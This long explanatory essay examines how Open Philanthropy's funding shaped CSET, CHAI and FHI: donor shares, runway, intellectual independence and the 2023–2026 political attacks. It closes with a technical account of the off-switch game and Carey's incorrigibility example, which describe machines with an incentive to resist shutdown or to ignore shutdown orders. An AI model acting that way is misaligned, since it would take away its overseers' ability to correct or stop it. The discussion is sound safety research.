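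FHI's experience strongly supports the opposing claim that universities stifle centers. It lost researchers and a pandemic project, and it could not spend money that a donor had already given. Yet CSET has grown at Georgetown, and CHAI has operated at Berkeley for a decade. Neither has publicly complained of similar problems, although a center that still needs its host has good reasons not to criticize it in public. FHI's staff could speak freely because the institute had closed. Known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often hosts stifle centers, but other centers may have had milder trouble that they have not disclosed.

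The difference seems to lie mainly in how well a center fits its host. CHAI's computer scientists work in a computer science lab, and CSET's security analysts work in a school that trains diplomats and officials. FHI was in a philosophy faculty but employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Fit can also change with the host's leadership. The Yale institute moved to Princeton when a new Yale president disliked its methods.

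How a center chose its host also matters. Several universities competed to host CSET, and Open Philanthropy's money gave its planners bargaining power. Bostrom started FHI with three years of funding in the faculty where he already had a post, and he had little reason then to negotiate hiring rules for an institute of 40 people. By the time FHI was that large, Oxford employed its staff and held its main grant. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. A funder starting a center can ask for terms on hiring and contracts, and for the right to move the grant elsewhere, before the university signs.

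## How much of a center's money comes from one donor

CHAI and CSET are legally part of their universities, but Open Philanthropy has been their largest source of money. Two quantities measure how much they depend on it. The donor share is the fraction of a center's money that comes from its largest donor. The runway is how long the center could continue at its present size if that donor gave nothing more.

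Centers with the same donor share can have very different runways, meaning the time they could keep operating after their largest donor leaves. If a center spends *B* dollars a year, receives *O* dollars a year from everyone except its largest donor, and has *R* dollars unspent, its runway is *R*/(*B* − *O*) years. For example, a center that spends $10 million a year and gets $2 million of it from smaller donors has a runway of six months if it has $4 million unspent, and three years if it has $24 million. Outsiders can estimate the donor share from published grants, but the runway is harder to estimate because a center inside a university seldom publishes its own accounts.

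### Open Philanthropy's grants to the two centers

| Center | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch |
| CHAI | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | Work by graduate students and postdocs |
| CHAI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Renewal |
| CHAI, total | | $17,710,796 | | |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch |
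| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| CSET | After the August 2021 grant | $3,330,000 | 3 years | Study of risky biological research |
| CSET, total | | $105,250,000 | | |

The amount for CHAI's renewal has been revised. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* notes an April 2024 update but does not give the earlier figure.

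CSET announced in its second round of funding that Open Philanthropy was increasing its support by $42 million, to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, but Good Ventures records the August 2021 grant as $38,920,000. The last grant in the table probably explains the difference. Open Philanthropy made it under its biosecurity program, for a project on dual-use research, meaning biology that could help people make weapons as well as medicines. The two grants add up to $42.25 million. In its third-anniversary timeline, CSET also dates both the new round and the launch of its biotechnology program to August 2021.

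Including the biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy's support for CSET averages about $15 million a year over the seven years it was meant to cover. The other three grants, for work on AI and security, total $101.92 million.

### CSET's donor share

CSET does not say exactly what each donor gave, but its *Funding Policy* sorts donors into bands by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more. Multiplying the number of donors in each of the other bands by the band's lower and upper limits gives the least and most that they could have given together.

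| Band | Donors | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $9,999,999 | 6 | $6,000,000 | $60.0 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 1 | $500,000 | $1.0 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 6 | $1,200,000 | $3.0 million |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 10 | $150,000 | $2.0 million |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | 6 | $15,000 | $0.1 million |
| Total | 29 | $7.9 million | $66.1 million |

Open Philanthropy's share is about 61 percent if the other donors gave as much as possible (101.92 / (101.92 + 66.1)) and about 93 percent if they gave as little as possible (101.92 / (101.92 + 7.9)). Adding the biosecurity grant does not change either rounded percentage.

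The calculation assumes that each band covers a donor's total giving since 2019, not a single year's. The best evidence for this is an older list, CSET (2023), which put Open Philanthropy in a band of "$100,000,000+". That fits Open Philanthropy's total since the launch and could not plausibly be one year's giving.

It also leaves out any grant Open Philanthropy made after those in the first table. A later grant would raise Open Philanthropy's share only slightly. For example, another $10 million would move the range to 63–93 percent.

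Finally, the calculation assumes CSET's list is complete and up to date, which isn't quite true. The list omits the Public Interest Technology University Network, which CSET thanked as a supporter in 2021. It also puts the defense technology company Forterra below $15,000, although Forterra gave at least that much in 2025 alone, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Such gaps probably change the result by about one percentage point at most.

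Both ends of the range are unlikely, because they require all 29 donors to be at the bottom or the top of their bands at once. According to its records, the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in November 2019, $3 million in March 2022 and $275,000 in October 2024. The total is $5,275,000, but the lower estimate counts it as only $1 million. Correcting this one entry lowers the top of the range to about 90 percent.

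The 2023 list allows a tighter estimate for CSET's first five years, because its band for large donors stopped at $6 million and contained only the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and Hewlett, which had given $5 million by then. By the same steps, everyone except Open Philanthropy had together given between $8.8 million and $21.4 million. Counting all four of its grants, Open Philanthropy therefore provided between 83 and 92 percent of CSET's funding in that period.

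### How long CSET could run without it

A donor's share of all the money a center has ever received is a poor guide to who is paying for it now. Open Philanthropy is not listed among CSET's 2025 donors, and the only gifts of $1 million or more that year came from Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. But Open Philanthropy's 2021 money was meant to last through 2025, so CSET could have received nothing new from its main donor that year and still depended on it for most of its salaries.

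The other donors' gifts up to 2023 averaged between $1.8 million and $4.3 million a year, compared with about $15 million from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had stopped giving then, the others would have had to give between four and a half and nine and a half times as much to keep CSET the same size. Until they did, CSET would have had to draw about $15 million a year from any reserves it had.

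Some of the other money was also restricted to particular work. The first two grants from Hewlett, CSET's best-documented second donor, provided $1 million a year for five years for the CyberAI project, which studies AI and cybersecurity. That money could not have kept the data team or the biotechnology program going. A second donor can also reduce its support, as Hewlett did with its 2024 grant, which was for the center as a whole but provided only $275,000 for twelve months.

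CSET could have replaced part of the money with government contracts, but then the agencies it advises would have been paying it, and it might have struggled, as Harvard's Russian Research Center did, to keep time for its own research. The National Science Foundation is the only government body on CSET's donor list. CSET evidently found a way to continue after 2025, since it was still recruiting in the autumn of 2026, including for a leader of a new team on the most advanced AI systems.

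### CHAI's smaller budget

CHAI has always worked with much less. Open Philanthropy's support rose from about $1.1 million a year under the founding grant to about $2.4 million under the renewal, or from 16 to 34 percent of the $7 million a year that Russell had hoped for. Adjusting for inflation between 2016 and 2021 would make the second percentage somewhat lower.

Open Philanthropy never seems to have expected to be CHAI's only funder. Its two-year forecast had CHAI spending $2 million a year, which would have been possible only if CHAI found other money or spent the founding grant faster than planned.

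The Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which already supported Russell's work in 2016, gave much less than Open Philanthropy. If all their money had gone to CHAI, it would have added $2.1 million over ten years to Open Philanthropy's $17.7 million, making Open Philanthropy's share 89 percent. The real share is lower by an unknown amount, because this total omits the National Science Foundation's payment for a workshop in 2022 and the private gifts that Russell mentions in his progress report.

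That sum also omits Berkeley's contribution, although the time of the professors Berkeley pays would be one of CHAI's largest costs if the center had to cover it. So although CHAI's donor share may be as high as CSET's, losing Open Philanthropy's support would not affect the two centers equally. CHAI would first lose the ability to take on students and postdocs. Doctoral students need support for about five years, so even two or three years of remaining funding could leave some of them looking for other money before they finished.

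CHAI's grant would also be easier to replace. The federal grant that Russell applied for in 2016 would have supplied 29 to 42 percent of what the 2021 renewal provides each year, and computer scientists at a large university can apply for several such grants. A policy center that needs $15 million a year has few comparable programs to apply to.

### One donor or many

In CSET's 2023 report, Murdick wrote that the center would be "diversifying our funding" in the coming year. CSET's 2023 list had 12 donors besides Open Philanthropy, none of them a company. The list in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) had 19, including Microsoft, Google Research, the software company Domino Data Lab, and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

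The *Funding Policy* lists 29 funders, ten of them companies or company funds. The newcomers include Google.org, Apple, Nvidia, the defense contractor Leidos, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems. Elon Musk's foundation has been on the list since at least 2023, and Musk also runs an AI company. CSET now offers membership of a "CSET Forum" to companies and foundations that want closer contact with its experts.

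Some of these donors have a direct interest in what CSET finds. The US government restricts Nvidia's exports of AI chips to China, and one of CSET's most widely read studies in 2024 examined how Huawei's AI chips were testing those controls. The same year, CSET researcher Sam Bresnick studied how American technology companies' business ties to China might affect their decisions in a conflict, and testified about this to a Senate subcommittee.

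The argument for having many donors is that none of them can close the center by withdrawing. Between October 2023 and September 2024, eight donors each gave at least $500,000 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense and technology. They included Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and a Defense Department agency. CNAS could probably survive the loss of any one.

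A center with one main donor is also exposed to changes in that donor's fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the funder had aimed to roughly double its grants in 2022, from about $400 million, but changed its plans midway through the year because the stock market fell. It still recommended over $650 million. CSET already had its 2021 grants by then, but a center seeking renewal that autumn might have had a harder time getting it.

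The argument for a single donor is that it can be patient and has nothing to sell. Murdick said in 2021 that CSET's funding let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". CSET's example is its work on semiconductors, which began in 2019, when by its own account there was very little research on why chips mattered to national security. By early 2022 it had published more than ten analyses, which it credits to its freedom to start on subjects before others saw their importance and to stay with them for years. A donor paying for a two-year project would probably have wanted a more established subject. Open Philanthropy has no chips or AI models to sell, although its donors' own investments may give them some interest in the industry.

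Raising money from many donors also takes up the time of people who would otherwise do research. CSET's *Director of Analysis*, an advertisement for the person who oversees research, includes dealing with funders and helping with proposals among the duties. CSET has also advertised for a *Strategic Engagement Specialist* to build relationships with supporters and manage funding proposals. The *Director of Analysis* advertisement lists funders, along with policymakers, in the audience that the center's research priorities should suit, but in its *Funding Policy* CSET attributes its agenda only to questions from policymakers and other leaders and to its own staff's ideas. The advertisement does not show that any donor changed a study, but a center that depends on dozens of donors has more reason to think about what they want.

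The amounts involved make the companies on CSET's donor list less worrying than their names suggest. By the same bands, companies and company funds have given between $1.3 million and $11.5 million, or 1 to 9 percent of all the money CSET has received. Google.org accounts for nearly all of the upper figure. Nvidia has given less than $15,000, roughly one ten-thousandth of the total. Even a gift that small may do harm, because it gives readers a reason to doubt what CSET writes about chip exports. CSET would arguably be better off declining such small gifts from companies it studies, since they add almost nothing to its funding.

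If every donor in 2025 gave the lowest amount in its band, companies supplied 43 percent of that year's money, nearly all of it from Google.org. The true share could be much higher or lower, but Google.org's gift shows how quickly a company can become important to a center once the founding donor stops adding money.

Having many donors also protects a center less if they would all leave for the same reason. Technology companies often oppose the same regulations, and their shares tend to fall together. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so a fall in technology shares could hurt Good Ventures as well as the companies.

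For a center like CSET, the safest mix of donors is probably several foundations and individuals with no business in the field, none of them paying for much more than a quarter of the budget. Funding from Hewlett, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Falls moves CSET only slightly toward this mix. Replacing Open Philanthropy's $15 million a year would take fifteen donors giving $1 million every year, and only six other donors have each given CSET at least $1 million in total since it opened.

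## Whether a donor-founded center is intellectually independent

Intellectual independence is a center's ability to choose its questions and publish its findings regardless of what its donor would prefer. A donor that supplies most of a center's money can close the center but does not necessarily steer its research, so a center can depend on one donor and still be intellectually independent. A center can also lose its independence to someone other than its donor, as Harvard's Russian Research Center did to the government agencies that kept asking it for work.

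Assurances of independence need careful reading. The Berggruen Institute, which works on philosophy and governance, gets all its money from one man's trust. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank that tracks the funding of other think tanks, reports in *Big Ideas and Big Money* that Berggruen's chief operating officer, Nils Gilman, told it the donor appreciates "the value of independence from external donor influence". Read literally, that phrase does not cover the influence of the institute's only donor.

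### Influence without orders

A donor can shape a center through its choice of leader, the wording of its grants, the center's hope that those grants will be renewed, the friends and colleagues it shares with the center's staff, and the outside posts those staff hold, so it seldom has to give orders.

Open Philanthropy openly chose the centers' founding directors partly for their opinions. The Quincy Institute lists "perspective filtering" among the effects of money on think tanks, along with self-censorship. Filtering requires no pressure, because the donor funds people who already sincerely hold its views. The founding grant did not change Russell's mind, but it gave him a budget and a place to train students, which academics with other concerns did not get. This effect has probably weakened at CSET, which has since had two other directors.

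The wording of the grants gave both centers wide latitude in choosing their work. In the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), an event transcript, a speaker asks whether a think tank's money pays for a service to the funder, an objective that someone else has defined, or the think tank's own ideas. The speaker argues that short-term project money can undermine independence even when it comes from several donors. By this standard, Open Philanthropy's money came with unusually few restrictions. Only about 3 percent of what it gave CSET went to a named project, a study of risky biological research, and about 1 percent of what it gave CHAI went to named projects.

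The funder set some of CSET's aims, and CSET decided what to write in pursuing them. *CSET*, Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk interview with Murdick, quotes him as saying that the center's work with current decision-makers and its training of future ones were "very much under the directive of our funders".

A center's hope that its grant will be renewed is harder to see from outside. When Open Philanthropy, its main funder, increased its support in 2021, CSET announced a "vote of confidence" in its work and its "policy outcomes". Staff who believe that a funder rewards outcomes have a reason to prefer questions on which officials are about to act, and perhaps conclusions that the funder would like officials to act on. The timing probably kept this pressure low at first. Open Philanthropy awarded CSET's large renewal about two and a half years before the founding grant was due to end, so few people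 there can have worried about their jobs until the 2021 money began to run out. CHAI's renewal came only seven months before its first grant ended, but its senior researchers had professorships.

The ties between the funder and the centers extend beyond the people who moved between them. Richard Danzig, whose argument about technological superiority Open Philanthropy used in its case for CSET, is a small donor to the center, and his views already had a sympathetic hearing there.

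Schneider asked Murdick how Karnofsky's fears about AI filtered down to the staff. Murdick agreed that mishandling AI could bring existential risks, then discussed mistakes that governments could make "right now" and the value of correcting myths that policymakers might act on. He may have picked up his belief about existential risk from the people around him or reached it alone. Many people who study AI for a living came to hold it without any grant from Open Philanthropy.

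Outside posts can pull a researcher toward interests other than the donor's or the center's. Russell and Nitzberg help lead an association that promotes safe and ethical AI, and by 2021 some CSET staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. Toner's seat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has drawn the most attention.

### CSET's written rules

CSET publishes its rules on independence alongside its list of donors. It bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas, and it accepts money from parties who "respect our commitment to intellectual independence".

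CSET also describes itself as nonpartisan and says that it neither advocates for policies nor lobbies for specific actions, although its publications may include researchers' assessments of what would promote security. Such assessment differs little from advocacy, because a researcher who shows that a certain export control would slow China's chip industry has given officials most of the information that a recommendation would contain.

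CSET follows Georgetown's financial conflict-of-interest rules and adds its own. Employees must tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and material interests that may overlap with their work. CSET enters these in an internal register, which it reviews biannually and whenever a project starts. If it finds a conflict, it can add a disclosure to the report or take the person off the project.

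These rules are sensible, but they cover only employees, not the investments or jobs of the people behind the center's funding, and outsiders cannot read the register. The nonpartisan rule also does not affect which questions a center studies. A center could treat Republicans and Democrats fairly and still study only what its donor cares about.

The written policy omits the most important promises. Murdick told Schneider that CSET had a "firewall" between its funders and its research: "They don't have any editorial control. They don't review who we hire." The policy contains no such statement, nor does it specify whether donors may see drafts, whether they have a say in choosing a director, or what the center would do if one objected to a paper. Murdick's word is good evidence of how CSET worked while he ran it, but a written rule would bind his successors and give staff something to cite.

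One safeguard he described was that CSET took no money from governments or corporations, so that it could answer questions without a conflict of interest. But its donors now include the National Science Foundation, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Schneider said the firewall "sounds great", but that the dynamic is different when only one person writes the check. He also saw a drawback in having many funders, since a think tank then has to stay mainstream enough for many people to write checks of $100,000 to $500,000. He doubted that such donors would have paid for CSET's Map of Science, which sorts about 240 million research articles into clusters to show analysts which areas are growing fastest.

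The Quincy Institute argues that disclosure lets outsiders check claims of independence, and it scores think tanks with five yes-or-no questions. CSET would earn three of five stars because it publishes a donor list, updates it every year, and sorts donors into at least four bands. It would miss the other two because it doesn't give exact amounts and its list includes an anonymous donor of at least $15,000. That score would make CSET "partially transparent," like the largest group in the institute's sample of 50 think tanks. More than a third of the sample published almost nothing about their donors. The score understates what readers can learn about CSET, because Good Ventures publishes the size of the main donor's grants.

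### OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* notes. Its 2017 grant to the laboratory, then still a nonprofit, came with a board seat. Karnofsky held the seat first, and Toner took it later, while working at CSET.

In October 2023 CSET published a paper, co-written by Toner, on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It was critical of OpenAI and more favorable to its rival Anthropic. The next month OpenAI's board, which included Toner, removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

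This can be read as strong evidence of independence. CSET published criticism of a company whose board included one of CSET's senior staff, in a seat that existed because of a grant from CSET's main funder. A center trying to please its donor might have shelved the paper or cut the passage.

On the other reading, the paper did very little harm to the funder's circle, because that circle had closer ties to the company the paper praised. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Karnofsky once roomed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded the company and is its president. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

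The paper's judgments of both companies may have been correct. A reader who knew only that Toner sat on OpenAI's board would expect the paper to favor OpenAI, while one who knew only about the connection between Anthropic and the funder would expect roughly what CSET published. The case therefore shows that Toner's board seat did not make the paper gentle on OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence that CSET is free of the donor's outlook.

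Board service creates a problem unrelated to the donor. A researcher who sits on a company's board has duties to the company and learns confidential information about it, which can conflict with the obligation to give readers a full account. CSET's rules require disclosure to managers and allow recusal, but they do not forbid a researcher from sitting on the board of a company the center studies.

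The ties to Anthropic also don't give the funder one obvious interest in regulation. An investor usually gains from light regulation, but Anthropic has supported tougher AI rules than its rivals have, and an investor could profit from rules that its own company meets more easily than its rivals do. Critics of Open Philanthropy have cited both possibilities.

### Politico's reporting in 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year government posts. The reporter, Brendan Bordelon, later wrote a series about the networks around AI safety, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

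Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with three colleagues, each of whom had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023) called this "covertly wielding influence" in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Critics cited by Politico feared that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because of the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

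The practice was legal, since a 1970 law lets nonprofits cover the salaries of such fellows. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, Open Philanthropy replied that it played no active role in screening or placing them. This answers only part of the complaint, because a donor that pays for a whole program does not need to pick each fellow if the people running it share its priorities. Open Philanthropy had also recently paid for a very similar program under its own name. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for a cohort of fellows in AI and biosecurity policy and says the program included matching them with host organizations.

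The same complaint could be made about CSET, whose donor-funded staff also advise officials and sometimes go to work for them. But CSET is easier to check because it names Open Philanthropy as its main funder and publishes its reports. A skeptic can search those reports for errors or a slant, whereas a fellow's advice to a senator leaves no such record.

Critics predicted that donor-funded experts would draw Congress away from near-term rules. That prediction is hard to test with CSET, which mostly works on present-day subjects such as chips and the supply of skilled workers. If anything, CSET has given Congress more material on near-term policy.

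### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the main accusation had reversed. Critics in Politico's reporting had suspected the network of protecting AI companies from regulation, but Trump administration officials now accused it of trying to strangle those companies. The officials' target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Moskovitz is one of its largest donors.

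David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, argued that groups tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The attacks became a campaign in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

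*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were trying to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a Spanish-language wire report, named Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy among the backers of effective altruism and reported that a memo circulating in the White House that week described the movement as globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism.

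*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, makes the most detailed version of the charge. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. One of its examples is a July 2026 open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. The nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards helped organize the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders is a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

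This shows that the people involved know one another and share donors, but not that Coefficient Giving asked for the letter, knew about it, or paid for it. About 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed, and they earn their living from the industry the letter would restrain.

Some of the accusers have money at stake themselves. Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he shaped policy, according to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called the waivers that allowed this a "sham". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers.

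The industry also funds its own political group, Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group planned to spend up to $125 million on congressional races in 2026, and its spokesman warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers" (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)). Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their firm, gave it $50 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's support for CSET averaged about $15 million a year, none of it for election campaigns.

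None of this refutes the accusation, since people with a financial interest can still be right about someone else's influence. Donors who favor regulation have also given their critics grounds for suspicion. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to election committees. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns that safety money does harm if it "flows too narrowly and visibly" (Leicht, in *The Flood*). CSET publishes a donor list, so it is less open to the charge of secrecy than Public First Action, but its reliance on one donor for most of its money is a good example of the narrowness that worries Leicht.

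The movement's replies have been mild. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He added that for many years the movement has given much more money to global health and development than to AI. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks effective altruism is only about AI, but it does not address the narrower complaint that a few donors pay for a large part of the expert advice on AI policy in Washington.

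The attacks were aimed more at the movement and at Anthropic than at research centers. They still matter to CSET, because officials who have heard that its main funder is an enemy of American AI may discount its work, however careful it is. Toner would presumably reply, as she did when she took over, that the center has no house view, which anyone can check by reading what its researchers publish.

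### Publishing against the donor

The strongest evidence that a center is independent is work whose conclusions its donor would have preferred not to see. Unlike a promise of independence, such work shows that the center can publish against its donor's wishes.

The absence or rarity of reports that displease a donor is much harder to interpret than their presence. Suppose that a center's staff agree with their donor on 90 percent of the questions they study, and that the center publishes 120 reports, about as many as CSET did in its first three years. If the center is completely free, about 12 reports will displease the donor. If staff soften or shelve half of those, only 6 will. But a completely free center whose staff agree with the donor on 95 percent of questions would also publish about 6. An outsider who counts the reports cannot distinguish self-censorship from agreement, and this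 is even harder when the donor picks like-minded directors.

CSET's paper on OpenAI is the best-known possible example of a center's independence from its donor, Open Philanthropy. But the paper criticized a company Open Philanthropy had helped and did not dispute anything Open Philanthropy believed. Its criticism resembled Open Philanthropy's own worry about races in AI.

By Murdick's account, Saif Khan, a former patent attorney at CSET, chose to study semiconductors himself and had several years to do it. He found that only democratic countries could make the equipment needed for advanced chips, which gave them a way to hold China back. The finding helped officials stay ahead of rivals, an aim that Open Philanthropy feared they overvalued. But many effective altruists also favor export controls, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government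 offices, secured influence* points out. So although Khan's work is good evidence that a CSET researcher could choose his own question, it is weak evidence that the center would publish an answer its funder disliked.

At CHAI the question seldom comes up in this form, because a theorem or an experiment with a Go program does not usually support one side of a policy dispute. Evidence that the center's approach to safe AI does not work, or that the dangers are smaller than Russell believes, would be awkward for Open Philanthropy. But academic computer scientists have good professional reasons to publish such evidence, since other laboratories would probably find it too.

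Two ambiguous cases out of more than 120 reports are weak evidence about CSET's independence, and the other reports may well contain clearer dissent. Finding out would require comparing CSET's publications with Open Philanthropy's stated positions and counting the conflicts, including any over whether advanced AI threatens humanity at all. Coefficient Giving could make this easier by naming work by its grantees that it thinks is wrong and renewing their grants anyway.

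## The donor's motives and the center's research agenda

A center that chooses its own questions may study ones its donor never had in mind. Agenda divergence is the gap between the reasons a donor gave for founding a center and what the center studies. A wide gap can mean that the researchers used their freedom well, they lost sight of the original problem, or the problem changed.

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for both founding grants, so readers can compare the topics and worries it described with the centers' later work. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy wrote only that CHAI "may focus on" certain topics, and for CSET it described a worry about Washington more than a research program. Paper titles and annual reports are the easiest things to count, but they are better evidence of what a center studies than of why it studies it.

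### CHAI's central idea

Open Philanthropy listed four groups of topics for CHAI in 2016:

- learning human values from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video;
- goals that contain partly defined terms, such as "health" or "death";
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and can calculate only so much;
- conceptual questions, such as how to weigh one person's values against another's and whether values stay stable over time.

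All four concern the same difficulty, which is that nobody can write down in full what people want.

CHAI's main answer is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing at the start what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the idea. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the robot has to work that out from what the human does.

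In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes a person who performs a task as if alone. In the cooperative version, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask. The paper includes a proof that performing the task as well as one could alone may not be best for the pair, because a slower or odder demonstration can give the robot more information.

The best-known application of this idea concerns switching a machine off. A machine with any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would instead let people switch it off. Russell co-wrote the paper, and CHAI and Open Philanthropy were among its funders.

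In the game, the machine can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the machine does not know which.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
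|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because the person stops the action exactly when it is bad. The machine's incentive to wait is 4, the difference between 6 and the next best result. If *U* is the value of the action to the person, the general formula for this incentive is

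min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

Here that is the smaller of 6 and 4. When the action is good on average, the incentive equals the expected harm the person would prevent.

The incentive comes from the machine's uncertainty, so a machine that was certain would gain nothing from waiting. If the action were good with probability 0.99, acting at once would be worth 9.8 on average and waiting 9.9, so the incentive would shrink to 0.1.

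It also matters that the machine treats the person's decision as information. Earlier work had tried to make a machine indifferent to the switch, which leaves it with no reason to protect the switch either. In the off-switch game, the machine learns something about the action when a person presses the switch, but not when lightning cuts the power.

### The assumption that the person judges correctly

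The figure of 6 is correct only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, and the machine puts the probability that the action is good at *p*, which is at least one half. Letting the person decide is then worth 10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 10(*p* + *q* − 1). Acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so letting the person decide is worth 10(*q* − *p*) more.

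So under these assumptions, the machine should wait only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the machine's confidence. In the example, the person has to be right more than 60 percent of the time, but if the machine is 99 percent confident, the person has to be right more than 99 percent of the time. This is a serious limit if the method is meant for machines that know much more than people do.

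Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized the problem and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They modeled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found that the machine has less incentive to wait for the person's decision as the person becomes less rational or the machine more certain. Designers cannot solve this by making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that makes it less useful.

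Other researchers have questioned the model of human error and the assumption that one scale can measure everything a person values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original formula for human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that earlier versions used a single measure of utility and extends the game to options people cannot rank against one another.

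*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) drew a different lesson from human error. If people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. The paper still suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience, even though this makes them less useful than they could be.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine that infers what people want can also infer wrongly. In its example, a programming error gives the machine a wrong idea of the person's reward in 10 percent of cases. Half the time, a risky action would reduce the person's reward by 50, but the faulty machine counts it as a gain of 54 and takes it even when ordered to shut down. This happens only 5 percent of the time, but the average loss of 2.5 is more than the machine can gain in all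 the other cases.

Uncertainty does not help here because the machine is uncertain only about what its designers made it uncertain about, and the error lies elsewhere. Carey found that programming the machine to obey every shutdown order solved the problem in the simplest version of his game, but not when the machine could avoid situations where it would receive the order. He concluded that safety should depend on one small part that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct model of everything a person might value.

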